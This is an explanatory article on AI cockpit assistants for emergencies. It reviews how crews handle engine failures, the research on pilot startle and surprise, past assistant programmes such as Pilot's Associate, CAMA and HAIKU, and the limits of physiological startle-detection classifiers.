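# AI Assistants for Cockpit Emergencies: Startle, Guidance and the Division of Authority Between Pilot and Machine

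## How a cockpit emergency is handled, and where an assistant could help

A cockpit assistant is software that interprets the state of the aircraft, the pilot or both, and then informs the crew, advises them or acts itself. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, first for fighter pilots and later for the crews of transport aircraft and airliners. Much of the recent work concerns emergencies, when crews have more to do and less time to think. But airline pilots already have a well-rehearsed way of handling emergencies, and any assistant has to fit into it.

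Engine failure during take-off is the standard example. Airline pilots practise it in the simulator but seldom meet it anywhere else. *Engine Failure During Takeoff* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, reports that failures shut down jet engines in flight about 40 times per 100,000 flight hours in the 1960s, while current engines fail less than once. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an industry group concluded in 1998 that crews handled the vast majority of engine malfunctions properly, but that some pilots fell short in recognising and handling them, partly because engines had become so dependable.

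### An engine failure at Sydney

On 8 November 2024 a Qantas Boeing 737 with 175 passengers began its take-off from Sydney for Brisbane. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Engine failure involving Boeing 737, VH-VYH, at Sydney Airport, New South Wales* (2026) reconstructs the flight. Before a take-off, the crew works out three speeds that govern it. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilots can begin to abandon the take-off and still stop on the remaining runway. At VR the pilot raises the nose. V2 is the lowest safe speed for climbing away after an engine has failed. Forty-five seconds into the take-off run, just as the first officer called "V1", the crew heard a loud bang and the airframe shuddered. A turbine blade in the right engine had broken away at a fatigue crack and wrecked the blades around it. It was too late to stop safely. The aircraft reached VR three seconds later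 and the captain pulled back on the control column.

An airliner's alerting system uses lights, sounds and messages to draw the crew's attention to a fault. NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues*, an undated table, lists what the pilots of an Airbus A320 would see and hear in the same situation: caution lights in front of them, a single chime, and an amber message naming the failed engine on a display system called the Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM). The alerting system holds back several secondary warnings so that they do not compete with the main one. The nose also swings off the runway centreline, the pilots feel a sideways force, and there may be vibration and a noise like a burst tyre.

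The table also lists stress, time pressure and startle as possible sources of confusion. Startle is the fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, together with the stress that may follow. Investigators thought it contributed to an accident at Maastricht in 2017, when a Boeing 747 freighter lost an engine during its take-off run. According to SKYbrary's *B744, Maastricht-Aachen Netherlands, 2017*, the crew tried to keep the aircraft straight without reducing thrust, until it was bound to leave the runway. The Sydney pilots, by contrast, recognised their engine failure immediately from the caution lights and instruments.

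When one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the thrust of the other swings the nose towards the failed engine, which makes the aircraft roll the same way. The aircraft also loses half its power and, according to SKYbrary, more than half its performance. The pilot flying controls the flight path and must counter the swing with rudder, keep the wings level, hold the speed at V2 and get the landing gear up once the aircraft is climbing. The pilot monitoring watches, runs the checklists and normally uses the radio. At Sydney the captain flew and the first officer monitored, but either pilot can take either role. The captain is ordinarily the pilot in command, who has final legal authority over the flight and responsibility for it, whoever is flying.

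Pilots learn their priorities as "aviate, navigate, communicate". Under "aviate", SKYbrary's *Engine Failure in Cruise* puts memory actions ahead of any written procedure. These are the few steps pilots know by heart because there may be no time to look them up. But some actions have to wait. In SmartCockpit's *ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for the Airbus A340, whichever pilot notices the fault first announces it, and after a failure at take-off the crew then takes no action on it until the aircraft is 400 feet above the ground on a safe path. The slides also include a reminder to consider the autopilot, which can hold a chosen heading, speed and altitude, freeing some of the crew's attention for the problem.

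The wait is meant to prevent mistakes like one in February 2015, when the crew of a TransAsia turboprop leaving Taipei had a fault in one engine and shut down the other. They realised too late, and the aircraft crashed into the Keelung River.

Once the climb is under control, the pilots turn to the checklist. On an Airbus, ECAM displays most of the emergency procedures line by line; other aircraft rely more on a printed or electronic handbook. American VA's *Abnormal and Emergency Procedures* (2023), a copy of an A320 handbook on a flight-simulation group's site, describes how the pilots divide the work. The pilot monitoring reads each line aloud and carries it out. During the procedure, the pilot flying takes over the radio as well as flying the aircraft. In the air, the pilot monitoring may move an engine's master lever only after the pilot flying has confirmed it, which guards directly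 against the Taipei mistake.

Such cross-checks are part of crew resource management, the practice of using every person and every piece of information available, and of speaking up when something looks wrong. SKYbrary's *Engine Failure at Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, a training case, describes an older accident in which this practice was missing. The left engine failed just after the nose came up, and the captain, who had been monitoring, abruptly seized the controls. The aircraft climbed at a pitch of 18 degrees, although the airline's procedures allowed at most 12, and it crashed. The case study lists a lack of mutual control and coordination among the causes, and says the engine failure alone was not enough to cause the crash.

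At Sydney the first officer made an urgency call to air traffic control 28 seconds after lift-off. The pilots compared what they had seen on the instruments, decided that the right engine was severely damaged, and began the checklist for that condition. They also asked for a runway inspection. The controller described debris and a fire and added, "I would suggest the engine is gone." The pilots could not see the engine well from the cockpit, so they had the cabin service manager ask an off-duty pilot on board to photograph it. From the picture they judged that the broken parts had probably not burst through the engine's casing.

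Sydney was right behind them, so the crew could easily decide where to land, but choosing a runway took more thought. The remaining fuel put the aircraft slightly over its maximum landing weight, and a landing on one engine needs more distance, so they planned to use a 3,962-metre runway instead of the 2,438-metre one they had taken off from. They flew a holding pattern while they finished the checklists and briefed the cabin crew, and landed half an hour after take-off.

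The ATSB praised the crew's quick and decisive response and credited training. The captain had passed a simulator exercise on this failure in June, and the first officer in October. Together they had more than 32,000 flying hours. The fault was also clear and isolated, on a route with a long runway close by, and an assistant would have had little to add. The case for an assistant rests on less practised crews, faults that are harder to identify, and pilots who react wrongly. But it would also be in the cockpit during emergencies like this one, and would have to stay out of the crew's way.

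### Where an assistant could step in

An assistant could help at several points in this sequence. In the seconds after the bang, it could use sensors to detect signs that a pilot is startled, which the other pilot may be too startled to notice. It could then help steady the pilot, for instance by pacing their breathing. While the pilot flying works to keep the aircraft straight, the assistant could point out a reading that nobody has checked, such as a falling airspeed. It could find the right procedure when the symptoms fit more than one fault. During the return, it could compare the weather, runway lengths and the condition of the aircraft, then propose an airport and a runway. It could also take control if the crew did nothing or did something dangerous.

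Mistakes generally become more dangerous further down this list, though not at every step. Misreading the pilot's state does little harm if the assistant only pulses a soft light in the cockpit in response. Confidently recommending the wrong procedure at 1,000 feet could lead a crew to shut down their only working engine. The crew usually has time to reconsider a poor choice of airport, but may have no time to correct the error if the machine takes the controls by mistake.

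### Fixed rules and adaptive assistants

Cockpits are already heavily automated, mostly with conventional systems that follow fixed rules. A typical example is the A320's engine-failure caution, which appears when the engine's core speed falls below idle while its master switch is on and nobody has pushed its fire button. The same readings produce the same caution for every pilot on every flight, which makes the rule easy to test and explain. But fixed rules can't account for circumstances they don't cover. The fire warning, for example, relies on temperature sensors, which a leak of hot air from the engine can also set off. NASA notes that pilots then have no obvious cue that the warning is false and may shut down an engine unnecessarily.

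Many of the emergency systems now in service are of this kind, including some that act on the controls. Bundeswehr University Munich's *Operator/Pilot Assistance* criticizes them for not relieving the pilot of the mentally demanding work of understanding the situation, deciding, and planning what to do next.

An adaptive assistant changes its help to suit the situation or the pilot. A learned assistant derives its behaviour from recorded data, whereas a conventional system follows rules an engineer wrote. Some systems are both adaptive and learned. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) write that automation aims to substitute for human control, while an assistant aims to amplify it. They helped to build several of the systems they review, so this distinction is best read as a statement of intent.

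An assistant meant to help pilots can also make their work harder. The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant compares where a pilot is looking with scanning patterns recorded from sixteen experienced airline pilots, and speaks a reminder such as "check speed" when the pilot neglects an instrument for too long. Five professional pilots who tried it in an A320 simulator looked more at the neglected instruments. The assistant tended to improve heading accuracy in the harder scenarios, but slightly increased both workload and deviations from the correct speed in the easier ones. Five pilots are too few to settle anything, but the result is plausible because spoken reminders also demand attention.

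### Early cockpit assistants

In 1985 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing a cockpit assistant called the Pilot's Associate, with parallel contracts of about $40 million each to Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Miller and Dorneich recount the programme's history in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (2006). The assistant was for single-seat fighters, whose pilots had more information than they could absorb. Two software modules assessed the situation and the aircraft's systems, two more made plans, and a fifth managed what the pilot saw. The software inferred the pilot's intentions from the mission plan rather than from measurements of the pilot's body. It could take some actions on its own, but only to serve the pilot's goals and, wherever feasible, with the pilot's authorisation, given in flight or before the mission. Both teams had flown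 a full mission in simulation by 1991. A successor for attack helicopters, at nearly $80 million, got as far as a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. Miller and Dorneich recall that most such projects faced conservative and mistrustful pilots, and changed their designs in response.

In Germany, Reiner Onken and his colleagues at the armed forces' university in Munich developed CASSY, the Cognitive Assistant System, in the 1990s. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports a successful field test in a research aircraft. Its successor, CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft), was for military transports. According to *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000), CAMA held one model of what a pilot should do, drawn from handbooks and air traffic rules, and another of the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot departed from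 both, the software had to classify this as an error or a change of mind. It then either warned the pilot and proposed a correction, or revised its own plan to match the pilot's new intention. Ten German Air Force transport pilots flew simulated missions with CAMA in 1997 and 1998 and rated it well for safety and efficiency, and flight tests followed in March 2000. The ratings are encouraging, but they are opinions and do not establish that the pilots flew better with CAMA.

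### The HAIKU project

These programmes were mostly military. Much of the recent European work on assistants for civil aviation comes from HAIKU (Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety). The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid €5.8 million, according to its entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's database of transport research. DFKI, the German AI research centre and a partner in the project, lists the French civil aviation school ENAC and the manufacturers Thales and Embraer among the participants. The project partners set out to build prototypes and to determine, for each one, what relationship between human and machine suits the task, what would make the machine's advice explainable, and how people should train it.

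*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU's research portal CORDIS, sets out HAIKU's six use cases. The first was an assistant for pilots dealing with startle. It led to a prototype named FOCUS, which tries to calm the pilot and guide their attention back to the instruments. The second was an assistant for planning and replanning routes. The other four lay outside the cockpit and ranged from air traffic control towers to the spread of infection in airport buildings.

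## What startle and surprise do to a pilot's thinking

The designers of FOCUS assume that a sudden event can briefly impair a pilot's thinking. The severity and duration of the impairment depend on the pilot, what has happened to the aircraft, and whether the pilot is startled, surprised or both.

Startle is a bodily reaction, whereas surprise is the mental reaction to an event that contradicts what the pilot expected. They often occur together, but Landman, Groen and colleagues point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that either can occur alone. Fuel that runs down faster than planned can surprise a pilot without startling them, because nothing happens suddenly. A clap of thunder in a forecast storm can startle a pilot who expected it. A loud bang during take-off is likely to do both.

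The startle reflex is easy to produce. In a laboratory experiment for the HAIKU project, twelve of fifteen people visibly reacted to a loud sound even though the researchers had told them to expect one. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* calls surprise common and the startle reflex rare, but only startles strong enough to make a pilot mishandle an aircraft may be rare.

### The first minute after a startle

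The startle reflex begins within a tenth of a second, usually with a blink, and runs down the body to the legs. It lasts about 0.3 seconds when mild and up to 1.5 seconds when intense, according to *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, a review for the FAA (Thackray, 1988). The heart speeds up, the skin sweats, and the whole pattern resembles the effect of an adrenaline injection. If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows, with rapid breathing and a release of the hormone cortisol (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*).

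The usual figures for how long startle disrupts performance come from a handful of old laboratory studies. In *Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle*, Thackray and Touchstone (1969) had thirty male students use a small control stick to keep a wandering spot of light at the centre of a screen, and press a button whenever they heard a quiet tone. Two minutes into the test, their headphones produced a 115-decibel burst of noise without warning. Tracking error rose by 65 per cent over the next five seconds and was still 16 per cent above normal in the five seconds after that. More than half of the error in the first five seconds came in the first two, when the reflex itself may have jerked the hand. The researchers found no reliable sign of impairment after ten seconds.

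A second burst, fifteen minutes later, raised the error by only 29 per cent, and only for five seconds. The students' tracking had already become worse by then, and their error just after each burst was about the same, so the smaller increase doesn't show that they had got used to the noise. For much of the minute after the second burst, they tracked better than they had before it, as if the noise had woken them up.

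People also varied widely around these averages. Thackray and Touchstone compared the eight students who tracked worst after both bursts with the six who tracked best. The first burst roughly doubled the weaker group's error, from 6.56 to 12.87 on the researchers' scale, while the better group's error rose from 3.67 to 4.08. Startle therefore disrupted tracking more in students who were worse at the task to begin with. M. Vlasak, who startled people with a klaxon in the 1960s, found the same.

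Thinking seems to take longer to recover than steering, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. Vlasak's klaxon disturbed people who were tracing an irregular line for no more than about three seconds. It disturbed people who were subtracting numbers mentally for 15 seconds according to Thackray and Touchstone's 1969 report, or 30 according to Thackray's 1988 review, though both cite the same paper. The longest precise figure comes from M. M. Woodhead, who found that people did worse at matching moving symbols against stationary ones for between 17 and 31 seconds when exposed to bursts of noise at 100 to 110 decibels. But Woodhead was studying noise as a distraction and had accustomed people to the bursts beforehand to make them less startling. Thackray and Touchstone therefore questioned whether the figure applied to an unexpected sound.

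In *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance*, Thackray and Touchstone (1983) tested a situation closer to an emergency. Thirty students who were not trained controllers watched a simulated air traffic control radar. After an hour the radar failed, and a noise from behind them signaled the failure, at 104 decibels for half of the students and 67 for the others. They then had to turn in their chairs and start a different task, pressing whichever of four keys matched a number on a display.

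Both groups took just under three seconds on average to make their first key press, but the times varied much more among those who had heard the loud noise. On video, some of them looked dazed and confused, while others turned and began almost at once. The loud-noise group also pressed more wrong keys during the first minute. Thackray's review gives 60 seconds as the upper limit for impaired thinking, apparently because of this result, but the impairment could have ended sooner and still raised the number of errors for the whole minute.

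The students in these experiments had much simpler tasks after the noise than a pilot has after a real failure. Thackray thought that startling people in a laboratory could reproduce only the initial shock of a real emergency. If the problem remains, a second phase follows in which people assess whether they can cope, and we can learn little about this phase from the laboratory studies.

Thackray's review also describes a field test in which researchers set off an air bag without warning in front of people driving cars, or made the bonnet fly up. The air bag startled the drivers more, but they turned the steering wheel slightly less, by an average of 72 degrees compared with 85 with the bonnet. They kept control in both cases. Thackray doubted that they took much longer to recover than people in the laboratory, though the published data do not show exact recovery times.

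The first two seconds matter most when the aircraft needs an immediate response, as when an engine fails on the runway. The practice of waiting until 400 feet to work on the fault gives the crew some time to recover from a startle before they have to diagnose anything.

### Why a startled or surprised pilot thinks less well

According to the theory that Chen and colleagues draw on, a startle makes the brain give priority to dealing with a threat. Attention goes to whatever is loud, bright or frightening, which leaves less for what the pilot was trying to do, such as holding the right speed or working through a checklist. Working memory, which holds the few facts a person is using at any moment, also suffers. The pilot still knows how to fly but finds it harder to focus on what matters.

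Surprise adds to a pilot's mental work, according to a conceptual model that Landman and colleagues published in 2017. The model starts from the idea that people organise what they know into frames. A frame is a set of connected knowledge and procedures for one kind of situation, such as a normal climb or an engine fire, and people interpret new information through whichever frame they are using. When the information no longer fits, they may need to switch to another frame, which the researchers call reframing. A pilot who hears a bang and suspects a burst tyre will look for different signs, and use a different procedure, from one who suspects an engine problem.

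Reframing takes deliberate reasoning, and stress interferes with that. Startle and surprise could therefore be worse together than apart, because the pilot has to find a new explanation when it is hardest to think of one. The pilot may stay confused or quickly settle on another wrong explanation. Calming the pilot could help with the confusion, but it would do much less for a pilot who is already calm and mistaken, and who needs better information.

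### A stall that pilots did not expect

Landman and colleagues tested how surprise affected twenty airline pilots, who had flown about 7,000 hours on average. They used an aerodynamic stall, in which the air meets the wing at too steep an angle and the wing loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down before doing much else.

In a moving simulator, the pilots practised the FAA's recovery steps on eight upsets, four of them stalls. The researchers had told them, falsely, that the second half of the session would test how realistic certain sensory illusions felt. Each pilot went through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half of them got the warning first. With the warning, they knew that the aircraft would stall as they crossed a landmark. Without it, they thought that the stall exercises were over. The researchers had also just asked them to rate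 their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so they were looking away from the instruments when a sudden tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots.

Sixteen of the twenty pilots began by pitching the nose down when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. The number who disconnected the automatic throttle early enough fell from eleven to six, and the number who used the pitch trim to help lower the nose fell from nine to three. The number who dealt properly with the stall warning and avoided setting it off again by pulling up too soon fell from ten to five. Fourteen pilots met fewer of these four criteria in the surprise stall than in the expected one, and none met more.

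Even so, every pilot recovered and none came near a critical safety limit. They lost 1,693 feet on average in the surprise stall, compared with 1,508 in the other. The poorer scores mean that they followed the procedure less closely, which did little harm at the altitude where they were flying but might have done more near the ground.

The pilots' first response took 4.1 seconds in the unexpected stall and 2.0 in the expected one, but part of that delay may reflect where they were looking. On scales from 0 to 10, their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, but their ratings of startle also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, so the experiment did not isolate surprise completely. Stress is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the pilots' heart rates went up by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls and they did not report significantly more anxiety in the unexpected one. The pilots'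 comments afterwards fit the idea of reframing. One "had to think for a moment and regain control", and another said he had been picturing a different task and "had to switch".

Many of the pilots had trouble with the steps even when they knew what was coming. The researchers had been unable to train them to full proficiency and accept that better-trained pilots might have coped with the surprise.

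### Startle, surprise and the work of flying

In the HAIKU experiment with the loud sound, researchers tried to separate startle from surprise. Forty-five volunteers, who needed no flying experience, did several tasks at once on a computer: watching gauges, keeping a cursor on a target, managing fuel tanks and changing radio frequencies when they heard an instruction meant for them. The researchers warned fifteen people about a loud sound before playing it. For another fifteen, the colours of the display inverted without warning. The last fifteen experienced both at once.

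The inverted colours made people sweat more but had no measurable effect on how well they did the tasks. After the loud sound, people made more mistakes with the radio instructions and spread their gaze less widely over the screen. After both, they were also worse at keeping the cursor on its target, and their heart rates stayed up for longer. When the groups were compared directly, radio mistakes did not differ significantly between people who had heard only the sound and people who had experienced both, so the results don't clearly support the reframing model's prediction that surprise makes the effects of startle worse.

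The inverted colours were also a poor test of reframing. Participants could carry on with the tasks without working out why the display had changed, and the next gauge fault came two seconds later, when the interruption had probably passed.

Chen and colleagues asked a similar question with 26 professional pilots, 14 of them captains, in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew eight scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, on a circuit at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Six of the scenarios contained a sudden event. Around the time of the event, a voice in the headset read out a digit every 2.5 seconds, and the pilot clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers measured how much more slowly each pilot clicked after the event than in a test on the runway.

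After each scenario, the pilots rated how much they agreed with statements such as "It made me physically flinch" and "I did not see it coming". Their answers produced a startle score and a surprise score, each from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Event | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Extra reaction time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure after take-off | 2.76 | 4.01 | 460 |
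| Wing flap stuck on one side | 2.63 | 4.22 | 330 |
| Cargo shift that pitches the nose up | 2.58 | 4.09 | 330 |
| False stall warning | 2.85 | 4.32 | 290 |
| Main flight display goes black | 2.07 | 3.94 | 170 |
| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 130 |
| Lightning strike at night | 3.28 | 3.44 | 120 |
| Normal landing | 1.29 | 1.82 | 90 |

The lightning strike startled the pilots most, yet they reacted to the digits about as quickly as during a normal take-off. To separate the influences, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

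extra reaction time in milliseconds = 65 + (49 × startle score) + (2 × surprise score) + an amount for the event + an amount for the pilot

The model uses a normal take-off as the baseline for every other event. Each extra point of startle was associated with a 49-millisecond increase in reaction time. The figure for surprise, 2 milliseconds, was not significantly different from zero. An engine failure added 257 milliseconds beyond the effects of startle and surprise.

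On these estimates, even a pilot who went from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would slow down by 196 milliseconds, less than the slowdown from the engine failure itself. With the pilots' average ratings in the formula, about three-quarters of the difference in speed between the engine failure and a normal take-off comes from the event and less than a quarter from startle. The share of digits pilots answered correctly was also about 25 percentage points lower after the engine failure than the model would otherwise predict, while neither startle nor surprise had a significant effect on accuracy.

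So handling a failure may take up more of a pilot's attention than the startle does. The timing of the effects also suggests this. Reaction times recovered soon after the lightning strike and the display failure, but stayed slow for the whole 28 seconds measured in the three scenarios where pilots had to correct the aircraft's movement. If this is right, an assistant that only calms the pilot would deal with the smaller part of the problem. Engaging the autopilot, if the aircraft is still controllable enough, might free more attention.

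This reading has two weaknesses. The events differed in many ways besides the need for manual control, and Chen and colleagues could not isolate its effect. The false stall warning, for example, needed no correction but slowed pilots nearly as much as the stuck flap, possibly because the alarm kept sounding. The researchers had also told the pilots always to put flying the aircraft first. A pilot who ignored a digit to keep the wings level was following that instruction, so slow clicks show that pilots had little attention to spare, but not necessarily that their judgement had suffered.

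The result for surprise contradicts Landman and colleagues less than it seems to. The model already includes a separate baseline for each event, so it mostly tests whether pilots who found an event more surprising than their colleagues did were also slower. They were not. But nearly all of the pilots found the engine failure surprising, and any slowing they shared would be counted in that event's baseline. The more surprising of the eight scenarios did tend to slow pilots more, though they also tended to be more startling. Landman and colleagues tested surprise more directly by keeping the event the same and changing what pilots expected, and they looked at the flying itself.

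The link between startle and slower reactions is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Schwartz, Deniel and Causse in which a startle did not make people worse at a single, controlled mental task. When the task was demanding, they did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can make up for a startle in a laboratory, where they face no threat and have only one task, but not while they are also flying an aircraft.

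This is plausible, but the older studies offer another explanation. A moderate startle may make people more alert. In an earlier experiment that Thackray describes, people took 893 milliseconds on average to respond to a first, unexpected burst of loud noise, and those with the strongest bodily reactions were the slowest. They took 416 milliseconds to respond to a later burst, and those with the strongest bodily reactions were then the fastest. Thackray suggested that the first burst aroused people too much and the second about the right amount. If so, researchers could find harm, no effect or even a benefit, depending on how strong the startle was and when they measured.

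Much of this evidence also relies on self-reports. The pilots in Chen and colleagues' experiment rated their startle after the scenario, when they already knew how well they had coped. A pilot might agree with one of the startle statements, "It immediately caused stress or frustration to me", because the aircraft was hard to control. Some of the link between startle and slow reactions could therefore arise because pilots who had more difficulty gave higher startle ratings. The volunteers in the HAIKU experiment reported some surprise even at a sound they knew was coming, so they may not have distinguished surprise from startle. Chen and colleagues recommend adding measurements such as heart rate and pupil size, although these also rise with effort.

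The pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. This agrees with the finding that better trackers' performance dropped less after a noise burst, but the more experienced pilots were also older, so the study can't show how much experience itself contributed. All 26 flew without a second pilot, so the results provide little evidence about how a crew would divide the work.

### Startle and surprise in real emergencies

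Pilots in simulators know they can't be hurt, a problem that records of real emergencies avoid. Thackray and Touchstone describe Ronan's collection of 2,790 emergencies in multi-engine aircraft, in which about 16 per cent of the crews' critical actions either made things worse or failed to help. Rigby and Edelman later took 32 of the more common emergencies and asked experienced crew members which were more stressful. They estimated that crews made mistakes in about 1 per cent of their actions in the least stressful emergencies and 25 per cent in the most stressful.

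This doesn't prove that stress causes errors. The most stressful emergencies are probably also the hardest to solve, so crews might make more mistakes in them even if they stayed calm. The stress ratings also came from people judging types of emergency, not from measurements of the crews involved.

In June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice briefly blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot, the automatic thrust and all three airspeed indications failed at the same moment. According to SKYbrary, the pilot flying only had to hold the nose where it was, but he pulled it up sharply. The other pilot did not promptly take over, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

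SKYbrary attributes the pilot's reaction to the startle reflex. The reflex may explain the first pull on the controls, but it can't easily explain the rest of the four minutes, because in the laboratory it is over in a second or two and its effects on thinking end within about a minute. The crew had also lost the information they needed to understand what the aircraft was doing, a problem that calls for reframing. Lack of practice may have mattered too. Holding a steady pitch is simple, but pilots are more likely to do it immediately if they have practised it by hand, which is why SKYbrary recommends regular manual flying. Poor coordination could also have contributed, because whatever caused one pilot's mistake, a colleague who took over early might still have prevented the stall. Nobody can tell from the outcome how much each factor contributed.

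SKYbrary also lists a cargo flight over northern Sweden in January 2016 as a startle accident. One of the two main flight displays on a Bombardier CRJ200 began to show false information at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The other main display and the standby instrument still agreed, but the crew did not use them to work out which display was wrong. The aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after the first false reading. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a display that went black barely slowed the pilots, because they could see at once that it had failed and could look out of the window or at the backup. The faulty display on the CRJ200 was more dangerous because it kept giving the crew a believable but false picture. Startle may have made the fault harder to notice, but even without it the crew would have had to compare the displays.

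Some reactions in real flights last much longer than any seen in the laboratory. In February 2020 a French Bee Airbus A350 was approaching Paris-Orly in good weather when a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, surprised the crew at 1,350 feet. The copilot, who was flying, began to climb away but then stopped responding for several minutes. The captain saw that the copilot was not reacting and took control. The copilot then took an unannounced action that brought the aircraft close to a stall, and the captain had to recover from that too. French investigators counted startle and surprise among the contributing factors. SKYbrary reports no known case in which both pilots seemed similarly startled at once, so one of them can usually help, but that pilot has to recognise the problem while dealing with their own surprise.

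## Detecting that a pilot is startled

Sensors might detect a pilot's startle from bodily signals even when the other pilot is too busy or too surprised to notice it. Software cleans the recorded signals and cuts them into short stretches, and a statistical model called a classifier labels each stretch by whether it looks like a startle. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that researchers at DFKI and ENAC developed for HAIKU.

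### From bodily signals to an alarm

Sharma and colleagues used recordings from four sensors. Electrodes measured the heart's electrical activity, and another sensor measured the skin's electrical conductivity, which increases with sweat. An earpiece tracked blood flow, and a chest belt tracked breathing. The classifier did not use gaze, another possible signal.

Some of these signals respond faster than others. *Physiological Sensor Suite*, a Delft University of Technology thesis (Bogaerts, 2023), puts the start of the muscle reflex at 20 to 50 milliseconds after a sudden stimulus. Heart rate and skin conductance begin to change after about 400 milliseconds. Bogaerts built a detector that used heart activity, brain activity, and muscle activity around the eye and in the shoulder, then tuned it on twelve people and tested it on ten others. It detected startle with high accuracy but surprise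 poorly. The weak result for surprise is plausible, since researchers still disagree about which bodily changes reliably indicate it.

Breathing makes the raw heart signal drift slowly up and down, and mains electricity adds a hum at 50 cycles per second. Sharma and colleagues filtered out both and smoothed the skin and breathing signals. They then extracted windows of 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds from the recordings. A longer window gives the classifier more data but delays its result. With a ten-second window, the alarm would come after the tracking errors in Thackray and Touchstone's experiments had faded.

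The software reduces each window to a few numbers, called features: the signal's average, variability, minimum, maximum and number of peaks above the average. The classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of features go with a startle. Sharma and colleagues compared three common types of classifier: a support vector machine, naive Bayes and XGBoost.

They also compared two ways of combining the sensors. In early fusion, a single classifier receives the features from all four signals. In late fusion, each signal has its own classifier and the majority decides, though the paper gives no rule for breaking a two-two tie. Late fusion worked better here, but *Cross-Subject Startle Detection for Pilots on the Flight Deck Using Physiological Signals* (Basavaraju, Jungbluth and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite on different recordings, so the best method probably depends on the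 data.

Finally, the classifier needs a threshold for how strong the evidence of startle must be before it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, the share of startles detected, but reduces specificity, the share of windows without a startle that trigger no alarm. Sharma and colleagues report only accuracy, the share of all windows classified correctly, which doesn't show how many of the errors were missed startles and how many were false alarms.

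### How well the classifier worked

The recordings came from the HAIKU experiment with the loud sound and the inverted display colours. Sharma and colleagues used recordings from 34 of the participants, none of them pilots, and had 17 samples of each condition. Each event came five minutes into the session, and the baseline samples came from the period before it. The noise reached 100 decibels, but the researchers had warned people about it and played three quieter noises beforehand.

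The table shows the best result for each comparison, all of them with late fusion.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance | Window | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle or baseline | 88.8% | 50% | 3 seconds | Support vector machine |
| Surprise or baseline | 89.6% | 50% | 7 seconds | Support vector machine |
| Startle or surprise | 85.7% | 50% | 10 seconds | Support vector machine and naive Bayes |
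| All three | 74.9% | 33.3% | 3 seconds | XGBoost |

Skin conductance alone separated startle from baseline with about 87 per cent accuracy, so the other three sensors added very little to that comparison. If further studies confirm this result, a wristband that measures skin conductance might be enough to detect startle.

But the sample was tiny. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the samples and tested on the rest, which leaves about seven test samples when there are two classes. One extra mistake changes the accuracy by 14 percentage points, and a classifier that gets six out of seven right scores 85.7 per cent. The published figures are averages, but averaging can't make up for having so few people. The researchers also tried several combinations of classifier, window and signal, so the highest score is likely to be partly luck.

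The labels are also a problem because they record which event a participant experienced, not how that person reacted, and not everyone visibly reacted to the noise. The startle was always a sound and the surprise was always a change on the screen, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish hearing from seeing. The data were split into training and test sets by sample rather than by person, so in the comparisons with baseline, both sets could have contained data from the same person.

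Sharma and colleagues also analysed the recordings afterwards, when they knew the time of each event and could cut the window to match. A detector in flight would have to find the startle in a continuous stream of data. It would also have to distinguish startle from the effects of hard work, fear and turbulence, none of which the baseline samples included. The study shows that startle leaves a recognisable trace in people sitting at a computer, but not that a detector could find that trace in a pilot during an emergency.

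### Measuring pilots in real aircraft

Two studies from 2026 used sensors in training aircraft, though they measured stress and workload rather than startle. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, had 35 pilots wear a chest strap and a wristband in a Cessna 172. The pilots flew a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, and rated their stress from 0 to 10 after each. The classifier's task was to detect whether a pilot had found a manoeuvre more stressful than expected from that pilot's other ratings and other pilots' ratings of the same manoeuvre.

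The classifier scored 0.61 on pilots it had not seen before, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. It scored 0.85 when trained and tested on the same pilots, but this score was misleading because overlapping windows from a single manoeuvre could appear in both the training and the test data. On a new manoeuvre by a familiar pilot, the best score for stress was 0.53, although with four manoeuvres per pilot there was little training data.

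Xu and colleagues argue that the way researchers divide their data affects the score more than the choice of sensor or classifier does, which would help to explain why published results vary so much. *Research on the evaluation model of pilots' in-flight stress state* (2026), for example, reports 95.56 per cent accuracy in separating two levels of stress, using heart and breathing data from 32 air-combat flights. The researchers divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn, which does not by itself prevent the same pilot's data from appearing in both training and testing.

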